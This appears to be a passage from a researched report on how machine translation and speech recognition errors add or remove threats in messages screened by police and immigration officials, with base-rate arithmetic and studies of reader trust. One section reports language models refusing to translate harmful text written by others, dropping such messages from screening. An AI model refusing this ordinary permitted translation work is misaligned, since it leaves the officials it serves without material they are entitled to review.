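The researchers also looked for causes by estimating how far each word of the output depended on the original sentence rather than on the words the software had already produced. Dependence on the original was fairly high for 45.6% of the abusive words, which suggests that the software mistranslated them. In one example, it turned "a gangly child" into a Catalan insult. The software was more likely to have invented the other abusive words.

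These rates are a poor guide to the errors officials face, because the software was translating out of English and the lists covered offensive words, not threats. Facebook's mistranslations of the "good morning" post, "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, would probably not have been flagged.

In October 2023, Instagram's translator added an accusation of terrorism to a user's profile. The profile contained the English word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God". According to the BBC's *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios*, anyone who clicked "see translation" saw "Praise be to God, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom".

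The user, who was not Palestinian, was testing an error that a friend had told him about. 404 Media reported that when he removed the word "Palestinian" and the flag, the Arabic phrase was correctly translated as "Thank God". He removed both at once, so his test does not show which mattered. After he posted about the error, the output changed to "Palestinian terrorists", followed by the flag and "Praise be to Allah".

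Meta, Instagram's owner, apologized and told the BBC it had fixed a problem "that briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations" in some products. The user said the error had lasted at least three hours. Six days later Meta had still not explained the cause, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*. Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, then both at the Center for Democracy & Technology, suspected that the system had learned from its training text to associate the two words. Their explanation fits the user's test, but they stressed that nobody outside Meta could be certain.

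If they are right, such errors do not affect people at random. An agency that used this translator to search profiles for the word "terrorist" would have picked out people for describing themselves as Palestinian and thanking God. Comparing the profiles would not have revealed the error, because all of them would have contained it.

### Lost negation, wrong senses and softened violence

The most detailed collection of critical errors in Arabic posts concerns mental health. In *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024) used Google Translate on about 20,000 tweets in standard Arabic and several dialects, which human annotators had already labelled as depressed, suicidal or neither. The researchers trained a program to recognize depression in English, ran it on the translations and looked for tweets that it no longer recognized as depressed. Among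 these they found about 2,200 mistranslations, of which about 800 were critical.

| Cause | Share of critical errors | What the tweet meant | Google's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | About a third | I want to die and be released | I want to die and kill you |
| Grammar | 25% | I really want to commit suicide | I really don't want to commit suicide |
| Spelling, missing vowels or punctuation | About 20% | Oh brother, I want to commit suicide | My brother wants to commit suicide |
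| Vocabulary | 17% | I have anxiety | I feel tight |
| Missing words | 7% | I wish to kill myself | I kill myself |

In the first example, the translation adds a threat. The writer wanted to escape from the world, but an official would read that the writer meant to kill someone else. Google made this mistake consistently. It also mistranslated the Gulf Arabic word for "want" as "father", so "I want to die now" became "My father is now dead".

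The second example loses its meaning because Arabic can use "no" for emphasis, much as an English speaker might say "No, I really do want to." Whenever a tweet used "no" this way, Google translated it as a negation and reversed the writer's meaning. A threat phrased like this, such as "No, I really will kill him", could come out as a reassurance.

When vowels are missing, a reader or a program may have to choose between two senses of a word. The Arabic letters نفس can spell "appetite" or "the same", and a tweet saying that the writer had no appetite was translated as "Even the food is not the same as eating". An official might question that sentence, but the mistranslation "My brother wants to commit suicide" is plausible, and an official who believed it would send help to the wrong person.

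The 800 errors are about 4% of the full set. That is probably a minimum for these tweets, because the method could find only errors that made a troubled tweet look untroubled. The figure does not apply to Arabic posts in general, because the tweets came from a collection about depression and Google's software has changed since. Errors that add a threat may also have a different mix of causes, since the method favoured errors that hide something.

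Automatic scores were a poor guide to these errors. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a translation with a reference, averaged 0.91 out of 1 on these translations, although every one contained a critical error. A rescaled version averaged 0.51. Scores were generally highest when the error changed very little of the text, for instance when the software dropped a word or mistranslated a negation.

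A translation can also make violence sound less severe without leaving it out. In 2024 a user of X, formerly Twitter, quoted a recording of a 15-year-old Palestinian girl saying عمو بطخوا علينا, or "Uncle, they are shooting at us." X's built-in translator, which runs on Google Translate, gave "Uncle, they beat us up." A filter for gunfire would miss the translated post, though a filter for violence in general might still flag it. If the recording were evidence in an asylum claim, the translation would describe a much less serious attack than the girl did.

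### Changed names

In November 2023, the same translator changed the meaning of a post by Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He had written "Otef Aza", usually translated as "Gaza Envelope", the Israeli area bordering the Gaza Strip. The translator rendered this as "Gaza Strip", so he appeared to be calling for the colonization of Gaza during a war. Google corrected the translation, but the anger continued for some time.

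Translation tools can also drop part of a name. In a video from the same war, a released Palestinian prisoner chanted "We are Mohammad Deif's men." Deif led Hamas's military wing. EzDubs, an AI tool that dubs videos, produced "And we returned to Muhammad", and the captioning tool TranslateMom produced "And we will return to Muhammad". Both kept only "Muhammad", one of the most common names in the Arab world, and an official could easily take the result for a religious slogan. Comparing two services exposed a problem with the translation of the Persian joke in ProPublica's test, but here it would have given false reassurance because both tools made a similar error.

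The tools also mistranslated place names. A woman said she went every day to the Netzarim Corridor, a zone Israel had set up in Gaza. In EzDubs's translation, she went "to this bed", and TranslateMom gave the name as "AL-Tarim". An investigator could not have learned where she had been from the EzDubs version, and might have searched in vain for a place called "AL-Tarim".

Translation software can also turn ordinary words into names. The Israeli military later blamed a translation error for its claim that a calendar in a Gaza children's hospital was a list of guards. Google Translate's camera feature, given a picture of the handwritten calendar, translated 38 of its 55 Arabic words correctly and turned the other 17 into something unrelated. A Thursday became "Al-Hamid" and a Sunday became "Al-Ahmad", which both look like Arab surnames. This makes it more plausible that software caused the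 military's mistake, though it is still unclear whether the military used any.

These examples from X all became known because people argued about them or shared them widely, so they, like the 2017 arrest, do not show how often such errors happen.

### Text invented during translation

A 2025 study by Alibaba found that language models "hallucinate", or invent content, in 33% to 60% of translations on a test set made up entirely of sentences that had already caused failures. Voss (2026), in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients*, cites the study but presents the figure as a general rate.

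For *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four commercial language models translate about 4 million English sentences, each into one of 11 widely used languages, which produced about 16 million translations. Three other models screened the results for hallucinations, and professional linguists checked the suspected cases. The researchers kept 5,435 confirmed failures, or about 0.03% of the translations. When they gave the source sentences for those failures to 17 models, most of the models failed on 33% to 58% of them, and one failed on 84%.

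An official cannot use this test to estimate how many messages in a file contain invented text. A doctor who tested a drug only on patients who had reacted badly to similar drugs would also find a high rate of bad reactions. The test is useful for comparing models. The researchers designed it for that purpose because recent models hardly ever failed older tests of this kind.

The study also counts text left in the original language, text in the wrong language and endless repetition as hallucinations, although a reader would normally notice all three. Wrong-language output made up 69% of the failures that GPT-4o-mini contributed to the test set. Additions made up 69% of those from Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's own model. In one of these additions, "I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" became a fluent Chinese sentence saying that the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, an online shop. A made-up place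 of purchase could matter in an investigation.

On the ordinary source text, the rate was highest for passages under 50 characters, the length of many chat messages, at about 0.24%. The software translated from English into languages with plenty of training text, so the rate for Sudanese Arabic into English could be much higher. The study also did not count mistranslations, so it would not have counted "I never paid them" translated as "I paid them", because the translation adds nothing.

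Rates are higher for a dialect with little training text. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), annotators checked 200 sentences in each direction from five language models translating between Bangla and Sylheti, which is spoken mainly in north-eastern Bangladesh. Typically, about 15% to 17% of the outputs contained invented or inconsistent content. Adding notes on the dialect to the instructions reduced this to 12.6% to 13.8%. "Inconsistent" can include ordinary mistranslation, so these figures are not comparable with Alibaba's.

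A misspelling can also cause a translation system to produce content that is not in the original, according to *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023). Such errors were often easy to spot in older neural systems because the output repeated words or was babble. Additions by language models are harder to detect, particularly when they are only partly unrelated to the original, according to *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026).

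### Text invented by speech recognition

When a message is spoken, software can invent content during transcription, before translation begins. The best-known measurement of this is *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), they ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper, the OpenAI model that New Zealand detectives used. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful. The harmful ones included violence, made-up associations between people or things, and false claims of authority.

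Together these figures imply about 50 harmful inventions in 13,000 clips, or 0.4%, and only some of them involved violence. A clip is usually only part of a conversation, so the rate for whole calls would be higher. Intercepted calls also often have long pauses and little speech, and the researchers found more inventions in recordings with either, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

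Whisper invents text far more often when a recording contains no speech. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues in which a large version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% on a different set with a model of the same size. Although these rates are much higher than 1%, the invented text in Barański's test was often fillers, subtitle-like phrases, or notes of applause, so an agency would waste time on it but seldom mistake it for evidence of a plot.

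*Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that when a recording contains speech, reviewers can recognize and filter out most of the text that the transcription software invents. That may be true of reviewers who understand the speech, but a detective who speaks no Mandarin would see only the English translation, where an invented sentence would look ordinary. If that sentence was translated correctly, a linguist could not catch the error by comparing the English with the Mandarin transcript and would have to listen to the recording.

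### Threats that software will not translate

General-purpose language models can also remove a threat by refusing to translate it. Developers train many of these models to avoid producing harmful text, so some decline to translate harmful text that somebody else wrote. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) identifies this as a key risk for agencies and companies that translate messages before screening them for abuse, because the refused messages never reach the screening program. A model fine-tuned for translation refused less often in every language tested.

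The known refusal rates come from small or older models. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused up to 8% of translation requests on two collections of social media posts when it was told to preserve profanity. That instruction probably made it more cautious. It refused 4% or less on the other two collections, which contained less offensive material.

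*MultiSlav* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on general sentences. GPT-3.5 returned empty answers for 0.55% of them and PaLM 2 for 0.12%. Whether a sentence was translated could depend on the target language. "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated correctly into Polish but triggered a safety filter when the target language was Czech.

A refusal is easy to notice on screen, but a program that sorts thousands of messages may classify the message as harmless because an empty line contains no threatening words. Even a low overall refusal rate could be serious, since refusals are concentrated among the messages that a threat review is supposed to find. Agencies can avoid missing these messages at fairly low cost by sending every refusal and empty translation to a linguist.

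### The chance of an error in a file of 200 messages

Officials often judge a person on a whole file of messages, so a low rate per message can still affect many people. Suppose each message has the same probability p of a translation error that adds or removes a threat, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one such error in a file of n messages is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the translation error that adds or removes a threat occurs in 1% of messages, the chance that a file of 200 messages contains at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 18%, so an agency that reviewed 1,000 such files would expect about 180 of them to contain at least one error. If the original messages contained no threats, every such error would add one.

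Both rates are assumptions. The measured figures include Alibaba's 0.03%, the 4% in the Arabic tweets and the 15% to 17% for Bangla and Sylheti, but they cover different errors in very different texts. None of them measures how often a translation adds or removes a threat in an ordinary person's messages.

The assumption that errors are independent is also unrealistic, because people repeat themselves and software tends to repeat its mistakes. At a rate of 1%, a file of 200 messages contains two errors on average. If the errors always came in groups of ten, only 20% of files would contain any, instead of 87%, but those files would look much worse because each would contain ten. Someone who often used the Arabic phrase for "die and be released" would seem to have repeatedly threatened to kill people, and an official might take the repetition as proof that the translation was right.

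## What a reviewer can infer from a translation alone

A reviewer who cannot read the original message can learn from the translation only what it preserves of the original wording. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, makes this limit exact. How far the reviewer should trust a translation that looks threatening depends heavily on how rare real threats are.

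### The inequality

A reviewer who cannot read a message judges it, for example as "threat" or "no threat", from its translation and everything else they have, including photos, travel records and the rest of the file. If that other evidence stays the same, the original text can affect the judgement only through the translation.

Conditional mutual information, written I(S;T|Z), measures how much T reduces uncertainty about S for someone who already knows Z. The unit is the bit, and the amount is never negative. I(S;R|Z) measures the same thing for the judgement. The inequality is

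I(S;R|Z) ≤ I(S;T|Z)

To prove it, split the information that T and R together give about S in two ways:

I(S;T,R|Z) = I(S;T|Z) + I(S;R|T,Z)

I(S;T,R|Z) = I(S;R|Z) + I(S;T|R,Z)

The last term of the first line is zero because the reviewer formed R from T and Z, so R adds no information about S beyond what T and Z provide. The two right-hand sides are equal and the last term of the second line cannot be negative, so I(S;R|Z) cannot exceed I(S;T|Z).

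Suppose that, as far as the file shows, a refugee is equally likely to have written "Les pagué" (I paid them) or "Nunca les pagué" (I never paid them). The reviewer needs exactly one bit of information to tell which. If the software returns "I paid them" in both cases, the translation provides none of that information, and even the most careful reviewer can only guess. If the software translates both sentences correctly, the translation provides the whole bit, though a careless reviewer may still misread it. The inequality limits how well the best possible reviewer can do, but it doesn't guarantee that other reviewers will do as well.

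Some wrong translations still contain enough information to work out the original meaning, but the reviewer doesn't know how to use it. Someone from Rosario who saw only "Tomorrow we smash it up at the stadium" might guess that the guitarist had written "la rompemos". An officer who knows no Spanish would take the English literally. If a translation drops "nunca" and leaves "I paid them", though, nobody could recover the missing word from the English alone.

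The limit no longer holds once a linguist opens the original, because the judgement then depends on S directly.

### How many threatening translations are real threats

This example uses only assumed numbers. An agency translates 100,000 messages, of which 10 are real threats. Nine of the 10 still look threatening in English. The software also makes 0.1% of the harmless messages look threatening.

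| | Real threats | Harmless messages | Share that are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Look threatening in translation | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| Still look threatening to a linguist who reads the original | 8.55 | 5 | 63% |

About 109 translations look threatening, and only 8% of them are real threats. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.08

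The last row assumes that the linguist keeps 95% of the real threats and 5% of the false ones. The share of remaining suspects who are real threats then rises to about 63%. That may justify further investigation, but more than a third of them would be innocent.

The software correctly renders 99.9% of the harmless messages as harmless, but the result is still poor because harmless messages outnumber threats by almost 10,000 to one. If 1,000 of the 100,000 messages were real threats, as might happen on a channel run by an armed group, the same software would produce about 900 threatening translations of real threats and 99 of harmless messages, so about 90% of the threatening translations would be correct. An agency that has learned to trust the software on such a channel could be badly misled when it uses the same software on visa applicants' messages.

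In *Responsible Gist MT Use in the Age of Neural MT*, Martindale (2020) argues that truly misleading output is rare and that neural translation is worth the risk for getting the gist of a text. Martindale, a computational linguist for the US government, was giving a personal view. Both points may well be right, and an error rate of 0.1%, for example, would count as rare.

Officers also have to know roughly what the error rate is. Suppose an officer has the right figures for everything else but believes that the software makes only one harmless message in a million look threatening, when the true rate is 1,000 times higher. The officer would expect 0.1 false threats beside the nine real ones. Reasoning correctly from the wrong rate, the officer would be about 99% sure that a message was a real threat when the probability was only 8%.

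The number of threatening translations could reveal the mistake, because this officer would expect about nine and get 109. But an officer who handles one applicant's file never sees the total. A manager who did see it might instead conclude that threats were more common than expected.

### Second readers of the same translation

Agencies often ask a colleague or supervisor to confirm a judgement. If that person reads the same English translation, the inequality applies to both readers together. They can correct each other's misreadings of the English, but neither has checked the source text. The same limit applies to a program that flags messages based on their English translation.

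Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, holds that if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors err independently, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors share one body of evidence, so they are independent only in how they interpret it. In their model, as jurors are added, the chance of a correct majority approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. *Jury theorems* also rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible, calling it wrong in almost all real applications.

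In this model, agreement among officers who read the same translation cannot rule out an error in it. With the numbers from the example, suppose each officer interprets the English correctly 90% of the time. If five officers independently read one translation and all see a threat, the chance that the threat is real is 8.1%. If a thousand officers do the same, the chance is 8.3%. If five people instead each checked the original, with the same 90% accuracy and independent errors, and all saw a threat, the chance would be about 86%.

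Adding readers helps up to a point. Three unanimous officers would bring the rate of misreadings down only to 3.7%, so a fourth and fifth remove a good many more. Adding officers after that makes the judgement look more secure but does not make it more reliable.

A linguist's check is not always independent. The 63% in the example depends on the linguist repeating only 5% of the software's false threats. If the linguist reads the English first, is influenced by it and repeats half of the false threats, the share of confirmed threats that are real falls to about 15%. The Israeli checker who at first passed the mistranslation of "payment" may have been influenced by the translation in this way.

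### Photos, profiles and earlier messages

Reviewers rarely have only a translation, and the other material can help a great deal. Suppose the file contains something ten times as common among people who send real threats as among people whose harmless messages the software has mistranslated. The chance of a real threat then rises from 8% to about 47%. Other evidence can lower it just as sharply. A poster for the guitarist's concert or a laughing emoji in his bandmate's reply needs no translation and would be strong evidence against an attack on the stadium.

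The material is useful only to the extent that it would look different if the translation were wrong. The bulldozer photo from the 2017 arrest would look much the same either way, so it should hardly change the 8%. Earlier messages are also weak evidence if the same software translated them, since it tends to repeat its mistakes.

Such material can also make an error more convincing, as the bulldozer did. Martindale describes a translation's believability as a combination of fluency, plausibility and the reader's own judgement, and warns that a wrong translation could raise or lower suspicion, for example when USCIS vets refugees.

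The inequality allows for all this because Z is on both sides. A reviewer with a detailed file may know a lot about the sender, and may even guess what the message said, but the translation can add only information from the original message that survived translation.

### Garbled text as a warning

Bad translations often look bad, so a reviewer often has a warning to be careful. *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output* (Popović, 2020) measured how often this warning is missing. Google, Bing and Amazon translated 222 English film and product reviews into Croatian or Serbian. Annotators first read only the translations and marked whatever they could not understand. About two weeks later, they compared the translations with the English and marked changes of meaning.

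45% of the words with a major error in meaning were in text that the annotators had found incomprehensible. Another 25% were in text they had found slightly hard to understand, and 30% were in text that had caused them no difficulty. Omissions were harder to notice, with about 70% in text that seemed comprehensible.

Text that reads badly can also be accurate. About 35% of the words that annotators marked as incomprehensible had no error in meaning. An officer who distrusted everything that read badly would send many accurate translations to a linguist while still accepting errors that read fluently.

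These figures count words, not messages, and they come from 2020 systems translating out of English. Current language models usually write more fluently, so the share of errors that look odd is probably lower now, but Popović's figures cannot show by how much.

### Knowing when to call a linguist

An officer in doubt can ask a linguist, but the officer decides whether to ask on the basis of T and Z, so the inequality limits that decision too. If two messages are both translated as "I paid them", one correctly and one incorrectly, and the files are otherwise alike, the officer has no basis for sending only the mistranslated one to a linguist. The USCIS manual has this problem because it left requests for expert translation to individual officers.

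In the 100,000-message example, suppose officers sent the linguist only the threatening translations that read oddly. If 45 of the 100 false threats read oddly, to borrow Popović's figure, and the linguist cleared all 45, the other 55 would remain alongside the nine real threats. Only 14% of those 64 messages would be real threats.

Officers could instead send every threatening translation to a linguist before acting on it. They would not have to spot errors themselves, and the linguist would read 109 out of 100,000 messages. Martindale recommends this kind of rule for critical decisions, with checking in proportion to the consequences, and argues that a fixed procedure discourages people from skipping steps.

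The rule does not help officers find the tenth threat, because its English translation looks harmless. About 99,900 translations look harmless, so any one an officer picks has about a one in 100,000 chance of being that threat.

### Whether a second translation system is an independent check

Unlike a second reader of the translation, a second translation system works from the source text, so it can add information. If the two translations differ in meaning, at least one is probably wrong, and an officer can see that without knowing the language.

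Agreement between two systems is harder to interpret. Suppose a second system also translates the nine real threats in the example as threatening. Its agreement is stronger evidence of a real threat if it repeats fewer of the first system's 100 false threats.

| False threats that the second system repeats | Share of agreed threats that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.1 on average (independent errors) | 99% |
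| 10 | 47% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 8% |

Even a modest overlap in translators' errors removes most of the benefit of comparing their translations. The most direct evidence on overlap comes from *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026), in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 each translated 1,700 passages of Pali, the ancient language of Buddhist scriptures. Three other language models then judged the 1,203 translations that differed most from published human ones. They found major errors, defined as ones that would mislead a reader about the passage, in 150 passages. In 132 of these, only one of the four translators had made a major error. Two had done so in 17 passages, three in one, and all four in none.

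So most serious errors were not shared between models, but the errors were not independent either. Given how many errors each model made, two models would have failed on the same passage about four times by chance. This happened 20 times, counting the passage that three models got wrong as three pairs. The true number may be higher, because the judges saw fewer than half of the translations of those 150 passages. But two models can get the same passage wrong in different ways, and a reader comparing the translations might notice the difference.

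Language models often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

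There are far more ways to mistranslate a sentence than to get a multiple-choice question wrong, so two wrong translations should match less often than these figures suggest. But this doesn't help if an agency compares only the two systems' flags. A harmless message can receive only one wrong flag, so two systems that both misjudge it will always agree. Reviewers would learn more by comparing the two English translations.

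Shared training data is one reason systems repeat each other's errors. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* reports that related systems invented the same abusive text for several different sentences, mostly when translating out of English. The exact wording appeared in the training data. A smaller model that had learned from a larger one also reproduced text the larger one had invented. Replacing a failed translation with one from an unrelated system improved quality more than using another model from the same family.

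Martindale and Carpuat (2025) followed this reasoning in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, a study of US intelligence analysts, when they chose two systems with substantially different training data. They deliberately included comments that the first system had mistranslated and the second had translated adequately, so their material cannot show how often both systems mistranslate the same comment.

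Comparing translations from two systems may not catch many slang errors, even if the systems were trained on different data. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes English-to-Spanish systems that all translated "picture" as "imagen" more often than their training data did, while the rarest alternatives disappeared. If systems generally favour a word's most common meaning, two unrelated systems could both translate "Traé el fierro" as "Bring the iron". Their agreement would reassure the officer, even though "fierro" is slang for a gun here.

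To find missed threats, an agency would have to run the second system on all 100,000 messages. If the second system had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would have a 90% chance of catching the tenth threat, but would also produce about 100 more false ones. If the first system missed the threat because of slang, the chance would probably be much lower.

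## Experiments on whether readers notice a wrong translation

People who cannot read the original often don't notice when a translation is wrong, and knowing a little of the language does not reliably help. The best evidence comes from an experiment with museum visitors in Washington. The study closest to officials' work tested 26 US intelligence analysts on public comments in Persian. Neither study was designed to test police or immigration officers, and neither used real messages from a case.

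To find out whether readers can detect errors, researchers have to show them correct translations as well as wrong ones. Suppose an officer doubts 40% of the wrong translations she sees and 35% of the correct ones. She can hardly tell the two apart. If 5% of all translations are wrong, only about 6% of those she doubts will be wrong, so a linguist who checked them would do little better than one who checked translations at random.

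### Museum visitors reading Spanish messages

Xiao and colleagues asked 452 visitors at Planet Word, a museum of language, to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the building and find something she had lost. Each visitor read four of her messages in Spanish, each with an English translation. For each message, visitors rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and rated their confidence. They then found out whether they had picked the right picture.

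The first and last translations were correct. The middle two contained errors, and the researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one kind of error. One group saw awkward English that did not affect the choice of picture. For example, one writer had looked at a string instrument in a display case, and the message was translated as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase." A second group saw translations that had the wrong meaning but still fitted the right picture.

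For the third group, the mistranslation matched the wrong picture. In one message the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages." The right picture showed characters spread across a floor, and the wrong one showed sticky notes on a wall.

The table shows which visitors rated each kind of error significantly lower than correct translations.

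| Error in the English | No Spanish (63 people) | Some Spanish (353) | High proficiency (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward wording | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong meaning, right picture still fits | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong meaning, points to the wrong picture | No | No | Yes |

Officials who cannot read a message are most like the 63 visitors who knew no Spanish. That group had only about 21 people and 42 ratings for each kind of error, so the study could easily have missed a difference as large as accepting 80% of the correct translations and 65% of the wrong ones. These visitors may therefore have noticed some errors, though probably far fewer than the 36 visitors with high proficiency, who noticed all three kinds despite being a smaller group.

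The result for the 353 visitors with some Spanish is more reliable. They noticed awkward wording but not wrong meaning. An officer who took Spanish at school might feel able to check a translation from Spanish, but the experiment suggests that the officer would miss errors in meaning.

Visitors chose the wrong picture much more often when the translation pointed to it. In the researchers' statistical model, a misleading translation divided the odds of a correct choice by about 9 (a coefficient of −2.18 on the log-odds scale). For example, if 90% of people would choose correctly from a good translation, only about half would choose correctly from a misleading one. Visitors with high proficiency did not show this drop.

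The experiment's design partly guarantees this result, because anyone who takes the English literally will pick the wrong picture. It is more informative that readers showed so little doubt. Visitors who knew less Spanish were less confident overall, but people were not significantly less confident when the translation was wrong. An officer who felt the same general unease could not use it to decide which messages to send to a linguist.

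Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who do not know Spanish rely on bad translations because they do not know how to judge them, rather than because they are sure the translations are right. Visitors misled by a translation were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but comparing the two did not help those who did not know Spanish well.

At the end, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 2.81 after awkward wording, 2.90 after misleading translations and 3.00 after wrong translations that had done no harm. The differences were small, but the first two averages were significantly below the third. Visitors seem to have lost some trust when an error was visible or when they learned that it had led them to a wrong answer, but officials seldom find out that a mistranslation has misled them.

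In some ways the visitors had an easier task than officials do. Half of the translations were wrong, and the researchers asked about quality every time, which gave visitors a reason to be suspicious. Spanish also shares an alphabet and many words with English, so even someone with no Spanish can guess what "instrumento" means. An officer looking at Arabic or Mandarin has no such help. But the visitors read single sentences without a case file, and they lost nothing by being careless. Xiao and colleagues warn against generalizing too far from such a low-stakes task, and add that people who volunteer for a study in a museum may scrutinize translations more carefully than most users.

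The errors came from language models, including GPT-4 and a small version of Llama 3, so the experiment covers the kind of software that officials increasingly use. But the researchers provoked some of the errors by misspelling or deleting parts of the Spanish, and then selected 16 translations, some correct and some wrong, that suited the task. The results therefore show how readers respond to such errors, but not how often language models make them.

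### Why readers trust smooth errors

In a pilot survey for *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed people flawed translations among good ones and found that clumsy language tends to reduce trust in a translation more than wrong meaning does. The survey measured trust but did not control for how the errors affected decisions, so Xiao and colleagues added the choice between pictures.

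In her dissertation, *When Good MT Goes Bad*, Martindale found that when people cannot read the original, whether they believe a translation depends mostly on how fluent it is, and also on how plausible it is.

She also compared early neural systems with the statistical systems they replaced, and found that the neural ones were consistently more likely to produce fluent translations with the wrong meaning. Improving a system's overall quality, for instance by adapting it to the subject matter, reduced these errors, so an agency can make them rarer by choosing or adapting its software well.

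Whether a mistranslation seems plausible depends on the reader. Suppose a Brazilian student writes "Hoje vou matar aula", which means "I'm going to skip class today", and the software takes the verb literally and produces "I'm going to kill the class today." A friend who saw this beside a photo of a beach would probably suspect the translation, but an officer screening student visa applicants for threats of violence might believe it, because the officer is looking for sentences like that.

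Readers in the 2018 pilot reacted strongly to awkward English, but visitors in the museum experiment who knew no Spanish did not rate it significantly lower than correct English. This may be because there were few such visitors, or because they blamed the writer. Someone who reads "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" and knows no Spanish cannot tell whether the odd word came from the software or the writer. Officials face the same uncertainty with messages from strangers, who may really write oddly, so clumsy wording is a less dependable warning than the pilot suggests.

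### Intelligence analysts reading Persian comments

In their 2025 study, Martindale and Carpuat tested 26 people at a US intelligence agency who triage foreign-language material for a living. The participants had at least three months' experience of triage with machine translation and knew little or no Persian. The researchers could not use the analysts' real material for security and practical reasons, so they used 61 reader comments from Persian-language news sites, about either the war between Russia and Ukraine or the armed groups Hezbollah and ISIS.

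The analysts read the comments as conversation threads and marked each one as relevant or "Nothing to Report". For each relevant comment, they also recorded whom it was about and whether it was positive or negative. They rated their confidence in these judgements. The researchers scored the participating analysts against the answers of two analysts who knew Persian and had done the same task from the original text.

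Twelve of the participants did their baseline tasks with a single neural translation of each comment. They scored nearly 80% on identifying whom a comment was about, 70.5% on judging its attitude, and between the two on judging its relevance. This order makes sense, since a reader can often spot a name in a poor translation but has to understand the sentence to judge its attitude.

The Persian-speaking analysts had also graded the translations. Participants scored 67.7% on attitude when a translation was poor enough that it might mislead, compared with 72.5% when it conveyed at least the gist. The differences for relevance and for identifying the subject were smaller. The differences may be small partly because the "poor" translations included some that the graders considered good enough only for judging relevance. With only 12 participants, even the largest difference could easily be due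 to chance.

The figure of 72.5% is worrying in itself because analysts misjudged the attitude of many comments even when the translation had the main points right. The comments were short, informal and lacking in context, as chat messages often are. Better translation software might therefore improve an agency's translations more than its staff's judgements.

An immigration officer would also often need to know the writer's attitude, for example whether an applicant's post praised Hezbollah or cursed it. Martindale and Carpuat conclude that analysts should not report anything from machine translation until someone who knows the language has verified it.

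The analysts' confidence predicted their accuracy better than the museum visitors' confidence did. When analysts were more confident, their odds of judging relevance correctly were about three times as high. This figure combines good and bad translations, so it does not show that analysts became less confident when a translation was wrong. An analyst may be rightly unsure about a cryptic comment but certain about a fluent translation that reverses the original meaning.

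Most participants thought the task was realistic. About 42% found it as difficult as their usual triage, the same share found it harder, and 15% found it easier. Some pointed out that they normally triage whole documents, which would give them more context.

The accuracy scores may still not carry over to analysts' daily work. The researchers chose threads that contained misleading translations, and more than half of the comments were relevant, probably a far higher share than in an ordinary collection of intercepted messages. Overall accuracy also does not distinguish between keeping an irrelevant comment and discarding a relevant one, although the second mistake is more serious in triage.

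The translations came from systems built before language models were in general use. Newer software might make fewer errors on these comments, but its remaining errors might be more fluent. The study cannot show which change would matter more. Participants who saw two translations of each comment judged relevance more accurately.

### What public servants think of their own use

Surveys of public servants have found high confidence in machine translation, including among staff who could not check it. *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (Vieira, 2024) describes in more detail the British survey that Carpuat and colleagues cite. Of the 103 participants who worked for the police, about 57 (55%) had used machine translation at work and completed the main questionnaire, compared with a third of the whole sample.

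In *Automatic translation in public services*, İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen (2026) adapted the questionnaire for Finland and analysed answers from 449 public servants, including 88 police officers. The table covers only respondents in each country who had used machine translation at work.

| | UK, February to April 2024 | Finland, September to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 829 | 368 |
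| At least somewhat confident that they could overcome language barriers with it | 89% | 95% |
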